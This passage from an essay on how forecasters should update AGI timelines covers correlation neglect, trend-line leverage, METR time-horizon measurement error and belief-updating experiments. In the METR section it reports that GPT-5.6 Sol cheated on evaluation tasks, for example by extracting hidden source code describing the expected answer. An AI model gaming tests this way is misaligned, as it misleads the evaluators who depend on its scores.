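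The five reasons for shorter timelines thus reduce to roughly two advances and a correction. The two advances aren't fully separate, since Wiblin attributes both to more computing power and training. Shortening timelines by a year could still be reasonable, because he presented the year as an overall judgment, and agents that arrived a year early could account for much of it. A reader who added up a few months for each row would have a weaker case.

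The same discount applies to disappointing results. Wiblin's case for the last row includes a café in Stockholm whose bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months under an AI manager, a shop in San Francisco that went from $94,000 to $64,000, and a test of month-long office projects in which the best model fully completed about 3% of tasks. The settings differ, but if current models share a weakness in open-ended planning, all three failures were likely to occur together.

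### Hearing the same news several times

Wiblin thought a one-year change was fairly typical of people who follow AI closely. Their agreement is weak confirmation because they had all watched the same releases. In December 2025, tens of thousands of programmers praised Claude Opus 4.5. Their reports came from many different projects, which is good evidence that the model was widely useful, but they were all about one model.

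Forecasters also learn from each other. Kokotajlo lengthened his timeline in August 2025 after talking to Greenblatt, so a reader who treated their revisions as independent would have counted some of Greenblatt's reasoning twice. Similarly, a reader who has already updated on a launch would count it twice by updating again when a forecasting platform's estimate moves after the launch.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people make it even when they know exactly how their information overlaps. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Everyone first had to pass a quiz on the set-up. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group saw all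 four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others from the averages.

In one round, the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. Someone who averages those four numbers gives computer A 62.5% of the weight instead of the correct 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

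The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (removed the overlap completely) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw averages and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original estimates. Among other participants, who were offered triple the payments, the medians were 0.65 and 0.02. At the normal payment level, seeing averages cost people about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

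Most people either corrected for the overlap or ignored it almost entirely, and the main difficulty was noticing it. The median score fell to 0 with only two computers and one average, but it was 0.25 with two computers and three intermediaries, although the arithmetic was no harder. When Enke and Zimmermann showed the same people both versions of the original task, the vast majority answered correctly. This suggests that forecasters could correct for overlap by listing the separate causes behind a set of news items, as in the last column of the table above, before judging how strong the items are.

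Correlation neglect doesn't bias timelines towards shorter or longer estimates. Computer A's estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, so people who double-counted it were right on average but moved too far in both directions. The swings in opinion after GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 look similar, although nobody has shown that double-counting caused them. Experience may not correct the habit, because ignoring the overlap can happen to give the better answer, as it did in the round described above, where the true number was 10.

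The score of 0.68 is not an estimate for professional forecasters. Participants with better school grades and reasoning-test scores neglected the overlap less. But all the participants knew exactly how the averages were made, whereas commentators on AI rarely explain how much of their opinion came from a company's launch post.

### When two signals are stronger than they look

A forecaster wary of double-counting can make the opposite mistake and give too little weight to independent evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, ask how likely a baby is to have a genetic trait after testing positive on two conditionally independent tests. The trait occurs in 1% of newborns, 70% of babies who test positive on test A, and 20% of those who test positive on test B.

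The probability that this baby has the trait is 98.3%. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Test A alone raises them to 70 to 30, a likelihood ratio of 231, and test B alone raises them to 20 to 80, a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of almost 58 to 1. Test B is strong evidence because it raises the probability from 1% to 20%, even though most babies who test positive on it don't have the trait.

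Piccione and Rubinstein asked 281 students in New York and East Anglia three versions of this question, describing the trait only as very rare. Between 1% and 3% answered in the correct range. Most used a simple rule, such as averaging the two percentages or taking the larger one, and only about a fifth gave an answer higher than both. The students got no reward for accuracy, and the survey was meant to identify the rules people use, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere.

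The same error is easy to make with AGI timelines when the date is close and the prior is low. Suppose a forecaster gives full automation of AI research a 1% chance of arriving by the end of next year. Either a measured speed-up at one company or a profitable shop under AI management would, on its own, raise this to 5%. If both happen, averaging the two estimates still gives 5%. If the two results are conditionally independent, the correct figure is about 22%. If both depended on the same new model and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of signals gives about 8%.

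## How the newest data point moves a fitted trend

Many forecasters plot each model's score against its release date, fit a line to the points and read off when the line reaches the level they care about, rather than multiplying likelihood ratios. A new model's score changes the forecast by moving the line.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters plot their logarithms. If y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon and t is the release date in months, steady doubling gives a straight line:

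y = a + bt

The slope b is the number of doublings per month, so the doubling time is 1/b. Ordinary least squares sets a and b to minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line.

### Leverage and influence

A point's leverage is the fraction of any change in its value that carries over to the fitted line at that date. If a model's leverage is 0.6 and its measured horizon goes up by one doubling, the line at its release date goes up by 0.6 doublings. For a model released at date t, one of n in the fit,

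leverage = 1/n + (t − mean date)² / (sum of all n squared distances from the mean date)

The newest model is always at one end of the line, so with n equally spaced points it is (n − 1)/2 steps from the mean date. The squared distances of all n points from that mean add up to n(n² − 1)/12. The newest point's leverage is therefore (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1)), which is 0.60 for five points and 0.35 for ten.

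A point's leverage depends only on the dates, but its influence, meaning how much it changes the line, also depends on how far it lies from the line fitted to the other points. A new model exactly on that line leaves the slope unchanged, however high its leverage.

Suppose five models come out three months apart and lie exactly on a four-month doubling trend, except that the last reading is one doubling too high. The last model comes out six months after the mean date, and the squared distances from that date add up to 90. The error adds 6/90, or about 0.067, to the true slope of 0.25 doublings a month, so the fitted doubling time falls to 1/0.317, or about 3.2 months.

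| Points in the fit | Leverage of the last point | Doubling time if it is one doubling too high | Doubling time if it is one doubling too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 3.2 months | 5.5 months |
| 10 | 0.35 | 3.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 20 | 0.19 | 3.9 months | 4.1 months |

The error grows when the forecaster extends the line. With five points, the line is 0.6 doublings too high at the last date and 1.4 doublings too high a year later. With ten points, the line is still less than 0.6 doublings too high a year later.

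A point with high leverage also pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its distance from the line understates its error. In the five-point fit, the bad reading is too high by a full doubling but sits only 0.4 doublings above the line. Dividing that gap by one minus the leverage (0.4/0.4) gives back the full doubling.

### METR's doubling times

In January, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its measurements, with doubling times for three overlapping periods. The table applies them to growth from 12 hours, about the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, to a working month of 167 hours, which takes 3.8 doublings.

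| Data since | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 750 days | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 500 days | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 340 days | January 2027 |

Changing the starting year of the trend moves the projected date by more than a year. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and the estimates for the other two periods fall outside it. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the selection of tasks but not from the choice of starting year.

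These figures also changed without any new model, when METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 existing models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for earlier models and higher ones for later models both make the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

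The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it kept their old values. Most of the other models came out between 2023 and 2025, so GPT-2, from 2019, is further from the mean date than the newest models are. That distance gives it a lot of leverage, which makes the long trend stable but also makes it depend on a few measurements of very weak models.

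The new suite also changes the rate of progress implied by GPT-5's August 2025 result. On the old tasks, its improvement over o3 was close to the seven-month trend. On the new tasks, o3 scored 121 minutes and GPT-5 scored 214, which implies a doubling time of about 137 days. The apparent return to the slower trend in GPT-5's first score therefore depended on which tasks were used.

The estimate for the trend from 2023 onward has since been steadier. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, puts it at 129 days, using data up to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

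### Errors in the newest readings

The worked example assumed an error of one doubling. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's own alternative analyses cover about that range.

| How the horizon is calculated | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14.5 hours |
| After METR's correction of March 2026 | 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Giving all models' success curves the same steepness | about 8.4 hours |
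| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours |

The first figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the others from an analysis that METR (2026) published in March. Each of the last four rows shows the result of one change to the corrected calculation.

METR fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths. Before the correction, its software penalised steep curves, which made all of them too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made progress look faster. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

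In the third row, oddly, better results on easy tasks give a shorter horizon. A few failures on tasks that take people minutes make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve at the long end.

Estimated task lengths are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The new suite lists 31 tasks at eight hours or more, and people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates, so these errors probably inflate the time horizons of the best models. METR roughly estimates the inflation at 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

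The private-task result depends on even fewer tasks. Opus 4.6 did very well on a small group of public problems about improving machine learning code, and leaving out all the public tasks cut its horizon by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the frontier moved during 2025. In a January note from METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

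The errors were even larger for the next models. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is almost eleven months of progress. When METR added the model to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, and METR considers none of the figures robust.

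A four-month trend starting from Opus 4.6 would predict about 27 hours for that date. The table shows the effect of having GPT-5.6 Sol as the last point in a fit whose earlier points are all three months apart and exactly on the trend.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | Doubling time, 5 points | Doubling time, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 6.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Left out | 71 hours | 2.9 months | 3.6 months |
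| Success | over 270 hours | under 2.2 months | under 3.3 months |

With a trend fitted to five points, the same model could lead a forecaster to report either a marked slowdown or a sharp acceleration, depending on the scoring rule. METR instead concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't then use that conclusion as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

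The newest point is also more likely to be an overestimate than a typical measurement is. METR and Epoch AI usually fit their trends to record-setting models, those that scored higher than every earlier release. A model whose score is too high by luck is more likely to set a record, while one whose score is too low may be left out of the fit.

### A jump or a new slope

Even a perfectly measured point above the line has two possible explanations. Progress may have jumped once and may now continue at the old rate, in which case the line moves up but keeps its slope. Or the rate may have increased, in which case the gap between new results and the old line will keep growing.

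Fitting a straight line across a one-time jump makes the underlying trend look faster than it is. Suppose ten models come out three months apart on a seven-month doubling trend, with an extra jump of one doubling between the fifth and the sixth. The fitted doubling time is 5.2 months, although it was seven months both before and after the jump. A forecaster using the fitted line would predict that four more doublings take 21 months, when at the true rate they take 28.

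Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, offered an example of the jump explanation when he suggested that o3 alone might account for the faster progress of 2025. His suggestion was reasonable given the data he had, but there were very few models after o3 to test it on.

The explanations become easier to tell apart with time, but slowly. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which implies a standard deviation of about half a doubling for each measurement. If the errors in two measurements are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. Over six months, a seven-month doubling time produces 0.9 doublings and a four-month doubling time produces 1.5, so the gap of 0.6 is smaller than that standard deviation. Over a year, the gap grows to 1.3 doublings. The actual comparison is somewhat more precise than this because models attempt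 many of the same tasks, so some of their errors cancel.

Epoch AI looked for a change of slope in the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and kept the one with the smallest squared errors.

The best-fitting date for the breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it, an increase of 85%. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI calculated a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the breakpoint over a single line. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio between two statistical models, so this one would raise a 50% belief in the breakpoint to 85%.

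That is fair evidence that one straight line is too simple, but it can't rule out a jump, because the two lines had to meet and a sudden rise could only appear as a steeper slope. Epoch AI also had not compared the breakpoint with a smooth acceleration.

Epoch AI's later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), dealt with both problems. It compared eight curves on four measures of progress: the ECI, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML (a set of machine learning tasks). One curve used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, which allowed both a jump and a change of slope. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process.

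The separate lines did best overall on three of the measures, showing both an immediate jump and a slope two to three times as steep. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year. On any single measure, several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. The data support a lasting speed-up in mathematics and programming since 2024, but they don't show whether the growth rate is still rising.

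METR faced the same choice again when it assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's, which had been about 1.7, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Those models finished training between July and October, so they were the latest points in the trend. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos and no lasting change, but that the internal models rule this out. They do make a single step less plausible, but Globaia reports that METR could not yet tell a one-time jump from a loop in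 which each gain speeds up the next.

The choice of older models mattered more. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since caught up, but it may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. A slow baseline would make later growth look like a large acceleration.

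In a commentary that Globaia summarises, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman estimate that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 instead of 2027 if the jump came from one larger training run and the real speed-up is 1.2 to 1.5 times.

In a newer case that is still unresolved, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the public ECI in November 2026, when the frontier would have been at about 168 at its usual rate of growth. If the trend since September 2024 were fitted to twelve evenly spaced models and the other eleven were on the line, this one would raise the slope from 14 points a year to about 15.3. Some of the gap may come from revisions to the index, since Epoch AI recalculates every score as it adds data. GPT-4's score was 125.8 in an earlier edition and is now 122.

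Six months after the jump, the frontier should be near 181 if the jump was a one-time event, or near 188 if progress is now twice as fast. Forecasters could write down both numbers before the next models appear.

### Remedies and their costs

Fixing the window in advance stops a forecaster from choosing the starting year that gives the most striking result. A rule such as "the last ten record-setting models" also limits the newest point's leverage, but the fitted trend then responds slowly to real change. Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, and models come out every three months. A year later, a fit to the last ten models still gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, while a fit to the last five gives 4.0. Publishing a long and a short window together, as METR does, shows how much the two estimates differ but not which is right.

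Another remedy is to give uncertain measurements less weight, usually in inverse proportion to their error variance. If the last of the five points in the worked example has twice the standard error of the others, it gets a quarter of their weight, and the fitted doubling time becomes 3.6 months instead of 3.2. This works only if the stated errors are right. GPT-5.6 Sol would get about a twentieth of Claude Opus 4.5's weight if METR leaves out the cheating attempts, but about half if METR counts them as failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is then much narrower. The weights would therefore depend on the same disputed choice as the score. The newest models also tend to have the widest intervals, so weighting discounts the data that would reveal a change soonest.

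Hierarchical models estimate many quantities together and pull each uncertain one towards the typical value. For example, if models usually fall within 0.3 doublings of the trend, the measurement error is 0.5 doublings, and a new model measures one doubling above the trend, the best estimate is that it is about a quarter of a doubling above it. METR tried an extreme form of this when it gave all models' success curves the same steepness. Of the methods it compared, this one best predicted results on held-out groups of tasks. The drawback is that a model that really does break the pattern will look more ordinary than it is until several others show the same change.

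A forecaster can average over several trends instead of picking one. Suppose they give equal weight to METR's three doubling times, so the average time for the time horizon to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours is about 530 days. A model released four months later then scores 1.6 doublings higher, and the forecaster allows a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings around each trend's prediction. By Bayes' rule, the weight on the 89-day trend rises from 33% to 48%, and the weight on the 196-day trend falls to 19%. The average drops to about 470 days, whereas switching entirely to the fastest trend would have cut it to 340. The result depends on which trends the forecaster includes and their starting weights, and the average hides how much the trends disagree unless the forecaster also publishes the separate results.

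The quickest check is to refit the line without its last point. In the five-point example, this returns the doubling time from 3.2 months to 4.0, so the whole apparent acceleration came from one model. Epoch AI did something similar when it compared curves, removing one observation at a time to see whether a different curve would come out best. The second fit is useful for showing how much of a revision rests on one measurement. It is less useful as a replacement for the first, because a forecaster who always dropped the newest model would notice every real change one release late.

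## Laboratory experiments on belief updating

Most people who read about a new model judge intuitively how much it should change their minds, rather than refitting a trend line. In the 1960s, psychologists began comparing such judgments with Bayes' rule, using problems simple enough to have a known answer.

### Bookbags and poker chips

The classic problem has two bags of poker chips. One contains 700 red and 300 blue chips, and the other contains 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant estimates the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

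Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip counts against it by the same factor. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the right answer is 97%. People typically answer between 70% and 80%, although 70% would be right after a single red chip.

In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reprint of his 1968 chapter, the psychologist Ward Edwards (2013) reports that people change their opinions in an orderly way, roughly in proportion to the Bayesian answer, but not by enough. He called this conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the shortfall did not change with the prior probabilities or the amount of data, but shrank when each chip drawn carried less information.

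Most later experiments had the same result. In a review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, Benjamin (2018) found overwhelming evidence that people infer too little from signals, even when the samples are small. In an experiment by Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), people behaved as if they had missed 28% of the signals. They also misread 19% of the signals that contradicted what they already believed.

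Benjamin found that people also underweight their priors, a mistake called base-rate neglect, which can hide conservatism. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance and then underweights that prior will drift towards 50% when encouraging news arrives. They may end up moving too far even though they also underweighted the news.

### Extreme evidence and plentiful evidence

People are not conservative about all evidence. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2012, first published in 1992), Griffin and Tversky asked students about a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time when spun. The students did not know which side it favoured. They saw the results of some spins and stated how confident they were that the coin favoured heads.

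Each head has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and each tail cancels one head. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both have five more heads than tails, so both have a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the correct confidence in both cases is 88%. The median student was more than 90% confident after the five heads but only about 60% confident after the 33 spins.

Griffin and Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, from its weight, meaning how statistically reliable it is. In *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) summarise the finding that people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. This helps to explain the answers to Edwards's problem, since eight red chips out of twelve is convincing evidence that doesn't look extreme.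 It also makes people overconfident after a short run of results that all point the same way.

By analogy, a model that solves five out of five famous problems may impress people more than one with a modest lead across hundreds of tasks, even when the second result is better evidence.

### Weak signals and strong ones

The experiments on conservatism did not test how people respond to a single weak signal. A signal's diagnosticity is the chance that it points to the right hypothesis, such as 70% for one chip from the bags above. Benjamin's review included 21 papers on two-hypothesis problems of this type. Whenever participants saw just one signal, its diagnosticity was at least 60%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A lot of AI news is weaker evidence than that.

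In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) expected people to overreact to very weak signals because people usually know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of how much it should count. If they realise their estimate is rough, it makes sense to pull it towards the strength of a typical signal, much as a hierarchical model shrinks an uncertain measurement. On average, they then give too much weight to weak signals and too little to strong ones.

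They measured a signal's strength, S, as the size of its log likelihood ratio, which is a different quantity from Griffin and Tversky's strength. If strengths and estimation errors both follow log-normal distributions, the average perceived strength is

perceived strength = k × S^β

where β is the variance of the logarithm of true strength, divided by that variance plus the variance of the reader's error. A reader who makes no errors has β = 1 and sees every signal correctly. As the errors grow, β falls towards 0, and the reader treats all signals alike.

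In March 2021, they tested this online with 500 people. Each participant heard about a green deck with more spades than diamonds and a purple deck with the proportions reversed. A computer picked a deck at random and showed the suit of one card from it. The participant then gave a probability for each deck, and more accurate answers improved their chance of a large bonus. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the arithmetic awkward. For example, 202 of the 337 cards in the green deck might be spades, which made a spade about 1.5 times as likely to come from the green deck as from the purple one.

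Each person saw twelve such draws. The signals had 16 strengths, with likelihood ratios from 1.02 to about 20. Nearly everyone updated in the right direction. People treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a diagnosticity of 64%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

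The best-fitting curve had k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. The table converts this curve into likelihood ratios and shows their effect on a forecaster who starts at 20%.

| True ratio | Treated as | Correct posterior | Posterior on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 21.6% | 22.5% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 42.9% | 39.1% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 71.4% | 56.8% |
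| 20 | 7.6 | 83.3% | 65.5% |

The overreaction to a single weak signal is proportionally large but amounts to less than one percentage point here. A strong signal produces a much bigger error in percentage points. When both decks had the same composition, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, which suggests that the overreaction to weak signals didn't arise only because people felt obliged to give some other answer.

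### Other priors, and a basketball game

Two follow-up experiments in 2024, each with another 500 people, tested how much the pattern depended on the set-up. One added decks so that the green deck had a prior probability of a half, a third or a quarter. The curve became flatter, with β = 0.61, and the switch moved to a diagnosticity of 68%. Base-rate neglect was mild, as people gave their prior about 94% of the correct weight. That would turn a 5% prior into about 6% before they took the news into account.

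In the other experiment, participants weren't given proportions. Augenblick and colleagues recruited basketball fans and described moments in an imaginary NBA game, including the score, the time left and which team had the ball. They gave the fans the leading team's chance of winning, then described the next possession and asked for a new estimate. As a benchmark, they used an online calculator built on past games. A basket barely changes a team's chances in the first quarter but can change them a lot late in the game.

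The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it. They switched from overweighting events to underweighting them around the third quarter. The curve was even flatter, with k = 0.40 and β = 0.41, perhaps because a basketball game is harder to reason about than a deck of cards.

With these values, the switch from overreaction to underreaction comes at a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A signal with a ratio of 1.5, roughly that of a fourth-quarter event, would get slightly too much weight in the card task and too little in the basketball task. This is consistent with the theory, in which people pull their estimates of a signal's strength towards whatever they consider typical for the subject. The figure of 1.8 is therefore not a general threshold between news that people overweight and news that they underweight.

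The pattern was stronger among participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning, were less sure of their answers, or gave more variable answers. It weakened with practice. These findings fit the idea that the errors come from a poor sense of how strong a signal is.

### Betting and share prices

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues therefore used the rule that, on average, a coherent person's belief movement should equal the fall in their uncertainty. They used the time left until the outcome as a rough measure of signal strength, because a goal in the last minute is usually better evidence of who will win than a goal in the first.

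They applied the test to more than 5 million transactions on the betting exchange Betfair between 2006 and 2014, covering about 260,000 events in five sports. In all five sports, the probabilities implied by the odds moved more than uncertainty fell early in games, but moved less than it fell later. In basketball, the change came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans in the experiment had switched.

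Options on the S&P 500 share index gave a similar result. An option's payoff depends on the index's value on its expiry date, so the prices of many options imply a probability for each range of values. Augenblick and colleagues tracked these probabilities over the last 100 trading days before each of 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018. Until a few weeks before expiry, daily news barely reduced uncertainty about the final value, yet the probabilities kept moving back and forth. About ten trading days before expiry, the fall in uncertainty began to exceed the movement in the probabilities.

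| Market | Extra movement for each unit of extra fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Coherent beliefs | 1 |
| Basketball | 0.81 |
| Baseball | 0.89 |
| American football | 0.91 |
| Soccer | 0.92 |
| Ice hockey | 0.95 |
| S&P 500 options, adjusted for risk | 0.73 |

The market tests are less direct than the experiments because other mistakes, including base-rate neglect, can also produce excess movement, and prices sometimes react more than individual traders' beliefs do. But a fixed feature of a market would not easily explain why its prices move too much early and too little late.

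The theory may also explain why share prices often respond too little to a company's earnings announcement. Earnings are strong evidence about the company's near future, and the theory predicts underreaction to strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues offer this only as an interpretation.

### When the pattern breaks

Later work has found conditions in which people overreact to strong signals as well as weak ones. According to Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, a signal's strength usually depends on several features. People start from an expectation based on experience and adjust it only as far as they notice those features. If they pay too little attention to one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the card experiments. If they neglect several, they can become too sensitive to another feature and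 overreact to weak and strong signals alike. Bastianello and Imas report a series of experiments that support this account.

Such oversensitivity can arise when a reader assumes a test's reliability instead of checking it. Suppose, for example, that the log likelihood ratio of a benchmark result is the size of the gain multiplied by the reliability of the test. The reader always assumes a reliability of 0.4, but this test's reliability is only 0.2. A gain of 1 should count as 0.2, but the reader counts it as 0.4. A gain of 5 should count as 1, a likelihood ratio of 2.7, but the reader counts it as 2, a likelihood ratio of 7.4. The reader overreacts to both results, although the card-task curve would predict underreaction to a likelihood ratio of 2.7.

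The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2023) predicts that people overreact when there are many possibilities to consider and the signals are noisy, and underreact when the problem is simple and the signals are precise. A forecast spread over fifty possible arrival years looks more like the complex case than an experiment with two decks of cards does.

The wording of a question can affect whether people underreact or overreact to the same information. In *The Inference‐Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), people underreacted to signals when they had to infer the underlying state but overreacted to the same signals when they revised a forecast of a future outcome, largely because they used different shortcuts for the two tasks. "Is AI progress accelerating?" is a question about an underlying state, and "When will AGI arrive?" is a question about a future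 outcome. If the result carries over to AGI forecasting, someone could learn too little from a new model about the pace of progress and still move their AGI date too far.

### From cards to AI releases

All these experiments and market tests concern cards, sport and shares, so applying them to AI timelines is an inference. Participants in the card tasks could have calculated the strength of the signal from the numbers in front of them. The basketball fans could not, but they knew the game well, and a large record of past games provided the right answer. The biggest difference with an AI release is that no such record exists, and disagreements are usually about how strong the signal is.

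One variation on the card experiment came closer to this situation. Participants learned only that the proportion of suits had one of two values, so they did not know how strong the signal was. The pattern persisted, and participants seemed to estimate the strength under each value and average the two. But they still had only two values to consider, both correct by design.

The theory also assumes that people know whether news should raise or lower their estimate, but with AI releases they often don't. In the earlier example of an on-trend release, Ana correctly raised her probability of AGI by 2030 and Ben correctly lowered his. When people are unsure of the direction, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to shrink their reaction towards zero, which generally produces underreaction. People may also ignore very weak news, or form a biased estimate of its strength because they relied on the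 company's launch post.

The theory fits best when it is clear which way the news should move an estimate but unclear how far, as with a surprisingly high score on a respected test. Even then, whether readers underreact or overreact may depend on the question. A new coding agent may be strong evidence about next year's programming tools but weak evidence about AGI by 2040, so the same reader could update too little about the tools and too much about AGI.

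This overreaction distorts timeline estimates most when many weak signals arrive separately. Suppose a forecaster at 20% sees one mildly encouraging development a month for a year, and each is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. The combined ratio is 1.1¹², or about 3.1, which should raise the estimate to 44%. A forecaster who reacts to each development as the card players did will update as if the combined ratio were 5.9, and reach 59%. With the flatter curve from the experiment that varied the priors, the forecaster will update as if it were almost 13, and reach 76%.

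A colleague who ignores the monthly news and reviews the whole year in December sees a single body of evidence with a ratio of 3.1. On the first curve, the colleague treats that as about 2.7 and ends at 40%. Two people with the same prior and the same evidence could therefore end the year about 20 points apart because one of them read the news as it came out. The difference could be larger, because the card players reacted less to several signals shown together than to one signal of the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky had found.

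Monthly news would do less lasting harm if it were mixed. Six encouraging and six discouraging developments of equal strength would cancel out, and the forecaster would correctly finish at 20%. But each step would add about two and a half times as much belief movement as the evidence justified. The probabilities from the long-dated options similarly moved back and forth while little uncertainty went away.

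People may also seek out the signals whose strength they overestimate. When participants in the card experiment could pay for more draws, they bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones, given what the information was worth to them. This might help explain why people follow every model launch but seldom read a long evaluation, though the experiment was not about news.

The curve can be used in reverse to correct a forecaster's published revision only if we know how the forecaster divided up the evidence. Cotra reported in 2022 that her odds of transformative AI by 2036 had roughly tripled in two years. If she reacted to all the evidence at once, as the card players reacted to a single card, the curve implies that the evidence warranted a ratio of about 3.8, so her update was too small. If she reacted to eight equal pieces, one each quarter, the curve implies a ratio of only about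 2, so her update was too large.

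## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for real events, revise them whenever they like, and receive a score after each question closes. Over hundreds of questions, researchers can see how the accurate forecasters revise their probabilities.

### Frequent updates and small ones

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a competition held by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The median question stayed open for 81 days. The main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

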